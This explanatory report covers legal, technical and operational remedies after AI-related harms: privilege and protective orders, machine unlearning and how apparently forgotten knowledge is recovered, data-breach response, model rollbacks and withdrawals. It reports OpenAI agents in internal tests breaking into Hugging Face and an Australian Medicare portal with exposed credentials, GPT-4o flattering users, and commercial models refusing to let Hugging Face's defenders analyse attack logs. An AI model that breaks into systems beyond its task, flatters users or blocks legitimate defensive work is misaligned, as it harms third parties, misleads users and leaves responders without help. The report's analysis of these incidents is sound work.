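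Heppner's lawyers said that some of what he typed had come from them. In a footnote, Rakoff held that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with anyone else. It made no difference whether anybody at Anthropic had read it. Rule 502(b)'s protection for accidental disclosures would not have helped, because Heppner typed the information on purpose and was not giving it to a court or a federal agency.

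A week earlier, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti had ruled the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where the plaintiff was suing her former employer without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), the company demanded all documents about her AI use, and Patti refused. He called AI programs "tools, not persons" and treated the material as work product, which he said loses protection only if a party discloses it to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

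Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, another employment case, in which Archie Morgan was also representing himself. She accepted that public chatbots collect data for training, but did not think this removed all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's emails, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had therefore given up confidentiality.

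The rulings conflict less than they appear to. *Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery* (Borden, 2026) explains that almost any voluntary disclosure to an outsider can waive lawyer-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless an adversary is likely to get the material. One message to a chatbot can therefore waive privilege and leave work-product protection intact. Heppner also lost on work product, but that was because he had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested that a chatbot might arguably count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it.

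The two judges seem to disagree about how much privacy a chatbot user can expect. Rakoff read the privacy policy as fair warning, but Dominguez Braswell thought users could reasonably expect some confidentiality despite such policies. Her view seems closer to how people use these tools. However, she did not have to decide whether it would preserve lawyer-client privilege. No federal appeals court had settled the question when Borden wrote in July 2026.

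Paying for a more private service may not be enough either. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that business versions of AI tools meet the confidentiality requirement, but that Rakoff's other two objections still apply when employees who are not lawyers use them.

In June 2026, a Texas court protected a client who had consulted ChatGPT without his lawyers' direction. The ruling may not help clients in federal court, because Texas defines work product more broadly, as material prepared "by or for a party". The next day, a New York court refused to let plaintiffs obtain a self-represented defendant's whole ChatGPT account from OpenAI. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge compared AI use to cloud storage, where a provider's technical access does not by itself end protection.

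None of these cases involved an opponent uploading another party's privileged email. The company in the settlement example did not choose to share its email with an AI provider, so *Heppner* gives the opponent little basis for claiming a waiver. Rule 502 would still govern whether the original mistaken disclosure waived privilege. The law firm Fredrikson recommends a non-waiver order as a backstop, but warns lawyers not to treat it as permission to put privileged material into public AI tools.

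### What protective orders now require

A protective order restricts what parties may do with documents they receive in a lawsuit. Bush (2026) reports in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* that most orders from before mid-2025 had no terms on AI. One early AI provision, from *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, bans uploading confidential data to any generative AI platform. This ban is hard to break by accident, but it also keeps lawyers from using secure AI tools to review large document collections.

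The clause that Dominguez Braswell wrote for *Morgan* allows AI tools only if the contract bars the provider from storing or using inputs for training, and from disclosing them to anyone else unless the service requires it. Any outside company that receives the inputs must accept equally strict duties. The provider must let the user delete all confidential information on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms.

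This would make a clawback much easier, but the clause appears to let the provider keep inputs for purposes other than training until the user asks it to delete them. It sets no deadline for deletion and does not require the provider to prove that it deleted anything. Dominguez Braswell also acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free or cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

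Morgan appeared to have put confidential information into an AI tool already, so the judge gave him ten days to name the tool. V2X then had ten days to say whether it wanted further relief. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the *Morgan* clause sets rules for future uploads but does not settle what to do about confidential data already in a tool. The Texas court went further and ordered the executive's company to list every document from the other side that it had given to ChatGPT. The judge left open whether the uploads had broken the protective order, but with such a list the other side at least knows which documents it needs to pursue.

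In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, residents near a Kansas City chemical plant sued its owners over toxic emissions. The owners wanted to keep every document they produced in the case out of "open" AI tools, meaning public ones that learn from what users submit. The District of Kansas extended its restrictions on these tools to documents that nobody had marked as confidential. This could help after a mistaken disclosure, because a document that reviewers missed may well have no confidential label.

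Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell accepted the owners' argument that clawing data back from such a tool is "practically impossible" because the developer uses the data to improve it. The residents called this speculative but did not answer it directly, and the owners had not submitted a statement from a cybersecurity expert, so the ruling is weak evidence about the technology. A provider that trains on uploads may do so weeks or months after receiving them, and until then it can remove a document from the training data like any other file.

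Even the definition of "open" varies from one order to the next. Berman (2026), in *Another A.I. Protective Order*, quotes a Nevada order that calls an AI system open if its source code, training data or underlying model is publicly accessible. By that definition, a downloaded model running on a lawyer's own computer is open, even if no document leaves the building. A public chatbot that trains on its users' data is not open if its developer keeps the model secret, though it would also fail the order's test for a closed system. Lawyers who rely on the label could easily pick the wrong tool.

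Some courts see no need for such terms yet. EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective/Confidentiality Order* (2026) describes a judge who declined a defendant's proposed clause but allowed the defendant to ask again later in the case.

### Getting a document out of a trained model

If the provider does train on the email, there is no file inside the model to delete. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text it has seen, and millions of other documents affect the same weights.

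The model may be unable to reproduce the email if it appeared only once in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models repeat more of their training text when the models are larger, when the text appears more often in the data, and when the user supplies more of it as a prompt. The risk would be higher if fifty memos had quoted the email.

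The most dependable remedy is to retrain without the data. The developer finds every copy of the email in the training set, including quotations in other documents, and removes them. It then repeats the training, either from scratch or from a version of the model saved before training reached any of those copies. If the search was complete, the new model cannot have learned from the email. The developer also has to replace the old model everywhere it is in use, along with any other models trained on its output.

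Retraining a large model without the document can cost millions of dollars. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the retraining needed by dividing the training data into parts and training a separate small model on each, with the models voting on the answer. To remove a record, a developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. The method doesn't suit large language models well, because each small model would learn from only a fraction of the text.

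Most research on language models therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights instead of starting again. The developer collects a *forget set* (the email and its copies) and a *retain set* (ordinary text that the model should still handle well). Loss measures how improbable the model finds a text, and normal training lowers it. A simple form of unlearning adjusts the weights to minimise

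*loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set*

where λ sets how hard the method pushes the model to forget. The minus sign reverses training on the email, so each step makes the email less probable, while the first term is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. If the developer pushes too hard, the model starts to produce nonsense. Newer methods therefore reduce the pressure as the forgotten text becomes improbable.

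### How researchers test whether a model has forgotten

Ideally, nobody could tell a model that has been made to forget data from one that never saw it. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs*. They invented 200 authors, trained a model on 20 questions and answers about each, and then tried to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could not have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers compared it with a model trained only on the remaining authors, and none of the unlearning methods they tried worked well.

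Testers can also reword the questions, or check whether the model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the text it was meant to forget, compared with similar text it has never seen. But a model may fail to give an answer that its weights still contain, so researchers also try to recover the information.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took a model that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which could not be inferred from the retaught ones. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts they had not retaught, which strongly suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden those facts rather than removed them.

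In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues recovered information that models had been trained to forget, without any retraining. They used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model costs less to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after the researchers quantized them to four bits per weight. Such unlearning changes the weights only slightly, so rounding can give many of them the same values they would have had without unlearning. A company could therefore undo unlearning by accident when it compresses a model to save money.

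In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of further training often restored what a model had seemed to forget. They concluded that the usual measures of accuracy can make suppressed information look erased.

A more promising method is to train a new model to imitate the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning. The new model learns the old one's behaviour, but much less of the knowledge that unlearning suppressed without removing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small language and arithmetic tasks, using fresh or partly randomised models. One version resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on clean data. It needed 60 to 80% as much computing as retraining, which is still a lot for removing one email.

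The company in the settlement example could not run most of these tests itself, because they require access to the model's weights. It would have to trust the provider or persuade a court to appoint an expert. A provider that runs the model on its own computers could instead block answers that reveal the email. This would be containment, and the filter would need some record of the email's contents to recognise them.

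### When regulators order companies to delete models

A regulator can order a company to delete a whole model, which avoids having to remove particular data from it. The FTC did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used millions of faces taken from users' photos to help train face-recognition software, and sold some of that software to businesses.

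The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, and the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete any face-recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The FTC relied on a sworn statement from the company that it had carried out the deletions. The company did not have to show how much any one photo had influenced a model, and nobody had to test whether a model still retained information about a face.

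Destroying a model works best when a company has trained a specialised model on data it can identify and controls every copy. Destroying a general-purpose model because its training data included one privileged email would cost far more and take the model away from everyone else who uses it. It also wouldn't remove the opposing lawyer's copy of the document.

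## What does the response to a data breach repair?

After a data breach, in which someone obtains data without permission, the company can usually do little about the copy itself. A clawback letter can recover a privileged document sent to a lawyer by mistake, because the lawyer has to answer to a judge, but it will not recover customer records from a thief. The company instead cancels the passwords the thief could use and warns the people the data describes. How much these steps repair depends largely on what leaked.

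### The response, step by step

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, took most of the usual steps in autumn 2026. It had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor had kept for training. A few of those records contained working credentials (passwords, keys and tokens), which let the attacker into other software that Cursor used.

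The first step is detection, which in this case came from Cursor's own monitoring. To contain the breach, Cursor then switched off the key it had given Fireworks, closed other routes as it found them, and shut down some of its own services as a precaution, which disrupted the product for a while.

It also began rotating credentials, which means cancelling leaked ones and issuing new ones. Cursor started with the riskiest and eventually replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, whether or not it had evidence of a leak. Rotation is slow because any program that relies on an old credential stops working until somebody gives it the new one. On October 29, one stolen credential still worked, and the attacker used it to put a tampered copy of a popular add-on into Cursor's extension store. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

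Cursor began notifying people the next day. It published instructions for checking a computer, sent administrators lists of the exact keys to replace, and asked the companies that had issued those keys to cancel them. The request to the issuers was especially useful because they could cancel a key even if the customer never opened the email.

After notification, a company monitors for further intrusions and for misuse of the leaked data. Cursor last saw the attacker on November 1. Compensation, if there is any, comes last.

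By mid-November Cursor believed it had contained the incident. Rotating credentials had restored control of its accounts, but the attacker had already copied session records, archived source code and emails that some customers had sent to the support team.

### Which leaked data can its owner replace?

| Leaked data | Can the owner replace it? | What the thief may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and tokens | Yes, often within minutes | Whatever the thief copied while they worked |
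| Card numbers | Yes, the bank issues a new card | The name, address and purchases stored with the number |
| Identity numbers, such as those on passports and driving licences | Sometimes, with effort | Personal details that still help with impersonation |
| Health, genetic, biometric and intimate information | No | The facts themselves, for life |

A company can stop accepting a fingerprint as a login, which makes a stolen copy less useful, but the customer can't change the fingerprint. Genetic data also reveals something about relatives, who may never have dealt with the company that lost it.

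Many leaks contain several of these kinds of data. The workplace software company Notion lost transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI through the Fireworks breach. In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion advised affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. A customer who had pasted in a password and a question about an employee's illness could replace the password but could not make the illness private again.

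It helped that most of the transcripts weren't labeled with their author or workspace, but this protects only people who didn't identify themselves in the conversation.

### Why leaked keys keep working

Cancelling a key is the most complete repair in the table and usually takes little effort, but many owners still do not do it. GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, searches the code that programmers publish on the website GitHub. In 2022 it found many leaked keys and confirmed that they worked. When it tested the same keys again in January 2026, 64% still worked, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

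A year earlier, GitGuardian had found that nearly 70% of the keys still worked, so only about one in twelve of those had stopped working since. At that pace, half of the remaining keys would still work in 2033. Newer leaks look worse, with 77% of the keys from 2025 still valid.

GitGuardian has an obvious interest in alarming figures, and these need qualification. A working key may open only something unimportant, such as an abandoned test account. The figures also exclude keys that GitGuardian cannot test automatically, which make up 46% of the leaks it considers critical. The share of dangerous leaks that remain open could therefore be higher or lower than 64%. But it is hard to think of a good reason to leave a published key working for four years. GitGuardian blames the fear of outages, since cancelling a key may break a product that depends on it. Some owners have probably never noticed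 the leak.

Publicly exposed credentials that still worked have already played a part in AI incidents. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they also used exposed login credentials to enter four accounts elsewhere.

The number of leaks is growing too. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.3 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of code updates written with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of updates overall, although a programmer still decided what to publish.

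Owners can also check that a key has been replaced. After a 2026 breach at Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products, the company told customers to revoke the keys they had stored with it, create new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change. SecurityWeek reports that one customer was affected and three others had seen suspicious jumps in their AI usage. Issuers could cancel any key they find in public, but this would sometimes break a customer's software without warning.

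### Do notification laws reduce identity theft?

All fifty US states require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. Lawmakers hoped this would reduce identity theft. People who know about a breach can close accounts or freeze their credit. A freeze stops lenders from checking their credit reports, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in their name. Having to announce breaches also gives companies a reason to spend more on preventing them.

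*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the best-known early estimate of the laws' effect, found that they cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of only 6.1%. The study used complaints that victims made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, it could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

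In a draft of their study, Romanosky and colleagues analyze 800 observations, one for each state in each half-year, using a regression that allows for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes over time. The draft's estimate was 5.7%. They also warn that victims often fail to report identity theft, and cite a survey in which 56% of victims did not know how the theft had happened.

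According to the published study, corporate breaches account for up to 35% of identity theft with a known cause, so cutting that part by 6.1% would reduce total identity theft by only about 2%.

Later work suggests that a breach notification law's details matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of individual provisions across all the states over about twenty years. The study used synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it. The weights are chosen so that the mix's earlier rates of identity theft follow a path similar to the adopting state's. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

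| What the law requires or allows | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| Those people can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must give notice even if they judge the risk to be low | About 5% more |

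The result for regulators is plausible because a regulator can investigate a company and force it to improve, while most people who get a breach letter can only protect themselves. It is less clear why notices about low-risk breaches would do harm. People who receive too many warnings may stop reading them, an objection the law professor Fred Cate had raised by 2005. But Kesari's data are reports of identity theft, so some of the increase could come from people who noticed and reported a theft only because a letter made them check. If so, this effect would make useful laws look less effective than they are.

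The evidence is not entirely consistent. Kesari cites a 2016 study by Richard Sullivan and Jesse Leigh Maniff in which some provisions reduced identity theft and others increased it. These studies also provide little evidence about leaked medical records or private messages, where the main harm may be that an employer or a relative learns something, which victims would not report as identity theft.

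### What monitoring and compensation add

Companies often offer free credit monitoring after a breach. The service checks a person's credit report and alerts them when, for example, somebody opens an account in their name. The person learns of the fraud sooner, but monitoring doesn't prevent the thief from opening the account, which a credit freeze usually would. Monitoring also doesn't help with a leaked diagnosis, which will not appear on a credit report.

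There is little good evidence on how much harm monitoring prevents. The studies of notification laws measure the laws as a whole and cannot separate people who signed up for monitoring from those who ignored the offer. Kesari suggests that states experiment with automatically enrolling victims in identity-theft protection. Victims would at least not have to sign up themselves, and introducing the policy in stages would let researchers measure its effect.

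Compensation works fairly well for ordinary fraud. Romanosky and colleagues cite figures for 2005 showing that thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim, but consumers lost only $422. Banks, shops and other businesses absorbed around 90% of the cost. These numbers are old and leave out the hours victims spend sorting out their accounts.

AI services have created a similar loss for businesses. Criminals steal access to a company's AI account and resell it, and the company receives the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. An AI provider could cancel such a bill, but it could not recover the computing power already used.

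Compensating people for a loss of privacy is much harder. Kesari notes that people who sue over a breach often struggle to show a harm that courts recognise, and then to prove how much money they should receive for it. Someone whose medical history has leaked may not know who has read it, and may never be able to trace a lost job or a broken friendship to the breach.

### How Fireworks gave the all-clear too early

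Fireworks noticed on October 6, 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. In its first public notice, it reported that the intruder had accessed keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored with the company. It said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

By November 9, outside investigators had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). Customers who replace their keys still cannot revoke copied weights.

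Some of this damage was new. On October 24, the intruder got into Fireworks' development machines through another company that hosted them, and reached more customer data. Fireworks' first notice may have been accurate when it was published, since it is unclear how much had leaked by then. But the company had been investigating for only about three days, if *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) gives the correct date for the notice. Finding no evidence of something in three days does not rule it out. A customer who relied on the notice would have replaced its keys and seen little reason to warn its own users.

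Notion had a smaller version of the same problem. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to contain only artificial test material. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on November 4. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved. Notion found real chat transcripts in the final dataset on November 8 and contacted the affected customers, less than 1% of its workspaces, the next day. Deleting the data from Fireworks was sensible, but it could not remove the intruders' copies.

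Uber had even less time. It says an attacker used its AI vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun containing it. The vendor told Uber on October 9, and Uber then cut the connection. Uber's own alerts had not gone off, presumably because the login looked legitimate. Uber, Notion and Cursor all trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that nobody has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

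The prompts and answers that pass through Fireworks' main service seem not to have leaked. Fireworks does not store them by default, and 杨's report says it found no evidence that any of them leaked, though it had not ruled out finding further damage.

### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

Fireworks informed customers early and had to revise what it had told them. OpenAI waited for a fuller account, which caused a different problem. During an internal test in June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents was researching medical spending without the safeguards the company puts on its public models. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data.

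Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the break-in |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency that runs Medicare |
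| September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 to 15 | 4 days | The agency checked the report and confirmed the weakness |

Most of the delay came from slow detection. OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI could stop its own agent but only the Australian agency could repair the portal. Anyone else who found the weakness in the meantime might have used it.

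Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wanted to give the agency a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. An early warning can be useful even with almost no detail. "One of our agents got into this website, and we are still finding out what it took" would have been enough for the agency to start work.

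The government was slow as well. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The email had gone to an address that staff checked once a day, and it described the incident as a security vulnerability, the sort of thing outside researchers report all the time.

The direct harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports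 that the company conceded on October 6 that it had botched its handling of the incident.

### When the tools refuse to help

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company was still investigating whether any customer data was involved. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that people download from it. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

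The security team wanted to use AI to read the attack logs and reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of malicious commands, the kind of material their safeguards are meant to block. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that the providers could not tell a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one.

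The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Because the team ran its own copy, no outside company could refuse its requests. Running a model this way also avoids sending logs, which may contain live passwords, to another outside company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). His company's business depends on openly shared models, which gives him a reason to favor such access. Attackers can also download the same models.

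OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for controlling access to data, proposes that responders send an AI provider proof of who they are and where their logs came from, so that the provider could make a narrow exception. Hugging Face could not have arranged this during an attack. A company that expects to rely on AI in an emergency should get its provider's approval beforehand, or keep a model ready on its own computers, and then test whether the model will read the logs of an old attack.

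## What does rolling back or withdrawing a model undo?

Hugging Face's security team ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, so nobody else could change it or switch it off. Most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the developer decides which version answers each request.

A developer rolls back a model by redirecting requests to an earlier version whose weights it has kept, so customers get the old model without installing anything. The developer withdraws a model by returning an error message instead of an answer. It can also keep the same weights and edit the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

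A developer that can repair a fault in its model overnight can also weaken the model without telling anyone, and customers may not notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how far people could use its new model for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers complained.

### Ways to correct a model after release

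In 2023 there was little public work on what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted the way security teams respond to cyberattacks and sorted the developer's options into five groups.

| Correction | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or admit only people on an approved list |
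| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Limit capabilities or features | Filter out malware, or shorten the text the model can take in |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shut the model down | Take it off the market and, in an extreme case, destroy it |

The table has no separate row for returning to an earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues treat it mainly as a fallback that makes the other corrections less disruptive. For example, a developer could let hospitals and power companies keep the current model while everyone else goes back to the previous one. They also warn that the previous model may have the same fault.

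Corrections can stop a fault from causing new harm even when they come too late for the first case. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can disable the account, but this won't contain a design that has already circulated. The developer can still restrict access to the model so that nobody else obtains another such design from it. This gives the developer time to repair the model and test the repair.

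Some failures do their damage before people can meet to discuss them. The paper describes how faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. It suggests automatic triggers for dangers that a developer can define in advance, and human judgment for the rest. It also suggests letting several people order a stop, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling a cord.

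O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate before withdrawing a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but few other products relied on either. Once thousands of businesses have built on a model, switching it off breaks their products and may send them to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to make corrections, and to require customers in critical industries to have backup systems. Neither withdrawal nor these safeguards work for models whose weights are already public.

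It is hard to tell how well companies have prepared, because a published plan does not show that a company can carry it out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that such policies closely match the proactive phases of China's emergency response framework. The policies usefully include tests before release and safety measures planned in advance.

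In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, sent developers a survey asking whether, in the past year, they had tested a worldwide rollback and held a live emergency drill. Its standard for a rollback was 12 hours. Of the seven companies it lists, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI responded. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not, though they may still be able to roll back or withdraw a model.

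### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

OpenAI had needed about twice that long three months earlier. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential.

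OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates, and The Decoder (2025) reported which users got the old version first.

| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI began sending the update to users |
| Friday 25 | It completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | It monitored feedback, and by Sunday the fault was clear |
| Sunday night | It changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
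| Monday 28 | It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users had the earlier version back, and paying users were due to follow later that day |

OpenAI could change the system prompt quickly because this didn't require changing the model's weights. The new instructions reduced the model's sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. The full rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults while moving so many people to another version.

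Even the full rollback left users with a flawed model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, report that OpenAI went back from the faulty version, which it called HH, to one from late March called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model did not become markedly less validating until GPT-5 arrived in August.

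A rollback can therefore remove a fault only if the developer has kept a version without it. Developers often discover a fault because it suddenly gets worse, and the version from just before it worsened may contain a milder form that nobody had measured.

### Why the tests missed it

Part of the fault came from training. After a model has learned from text, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Among other changes, the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

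OpenAI then tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who still had the old one. Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

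An A/B test of that kind was poorly suited to catching this fault, because OpenAI was measuring whether the model pleased people, and the fault was that it pleased them too much. A bigger trial would only have made the company more confident.

Staff who tried the model before release told OpenAI that it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, OpenAI had found the fault before release and gave more weight to the trial results than to the people who found it.

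OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have measured this fault in advance.

### What a staged release can catch

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small share of users, checks the results, and then widens access. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Releasing an update to 1% of them first would limit initial exposure to 5 million. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm about 50 people in the first stage, compared with 5,000 in a full release. But if the developer missed the problem and released the update to the other 99%, it would still harm about 5,000 people.

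Five million people are enough to reveal quite rare problems, provided that the developer looks for them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which would be about 3,500 people in a first stage of 5 million. If an update raised that number by a tenth, to 3,850, the increase would stand out clearly against the users who still had the old version, because chance alone would typically move the total by about 60 (the square root of 3,500).

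In spring 2025, however, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The first stage would have shown satisfied users, as the A/B test did.

The stage also has to last long enough. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If dependence on a chatbot takes six weeks to develop, a trial of a few days won't reveal it, however many people take part.

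Developers also stage releases by how much they trust the users. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as DW reported. This keeps a powerful model away from criminals while the developer improves its safeguards. But it is a poor way to learn what criminals would do with the model, because a vetted bank has little reason to misuse it. It would also reveal little about how a lonely teenager might use it.

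### How fast Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

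The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute to find out when his account would lose access. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that the answers stopped at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. He then got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, but this was still very fast for a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

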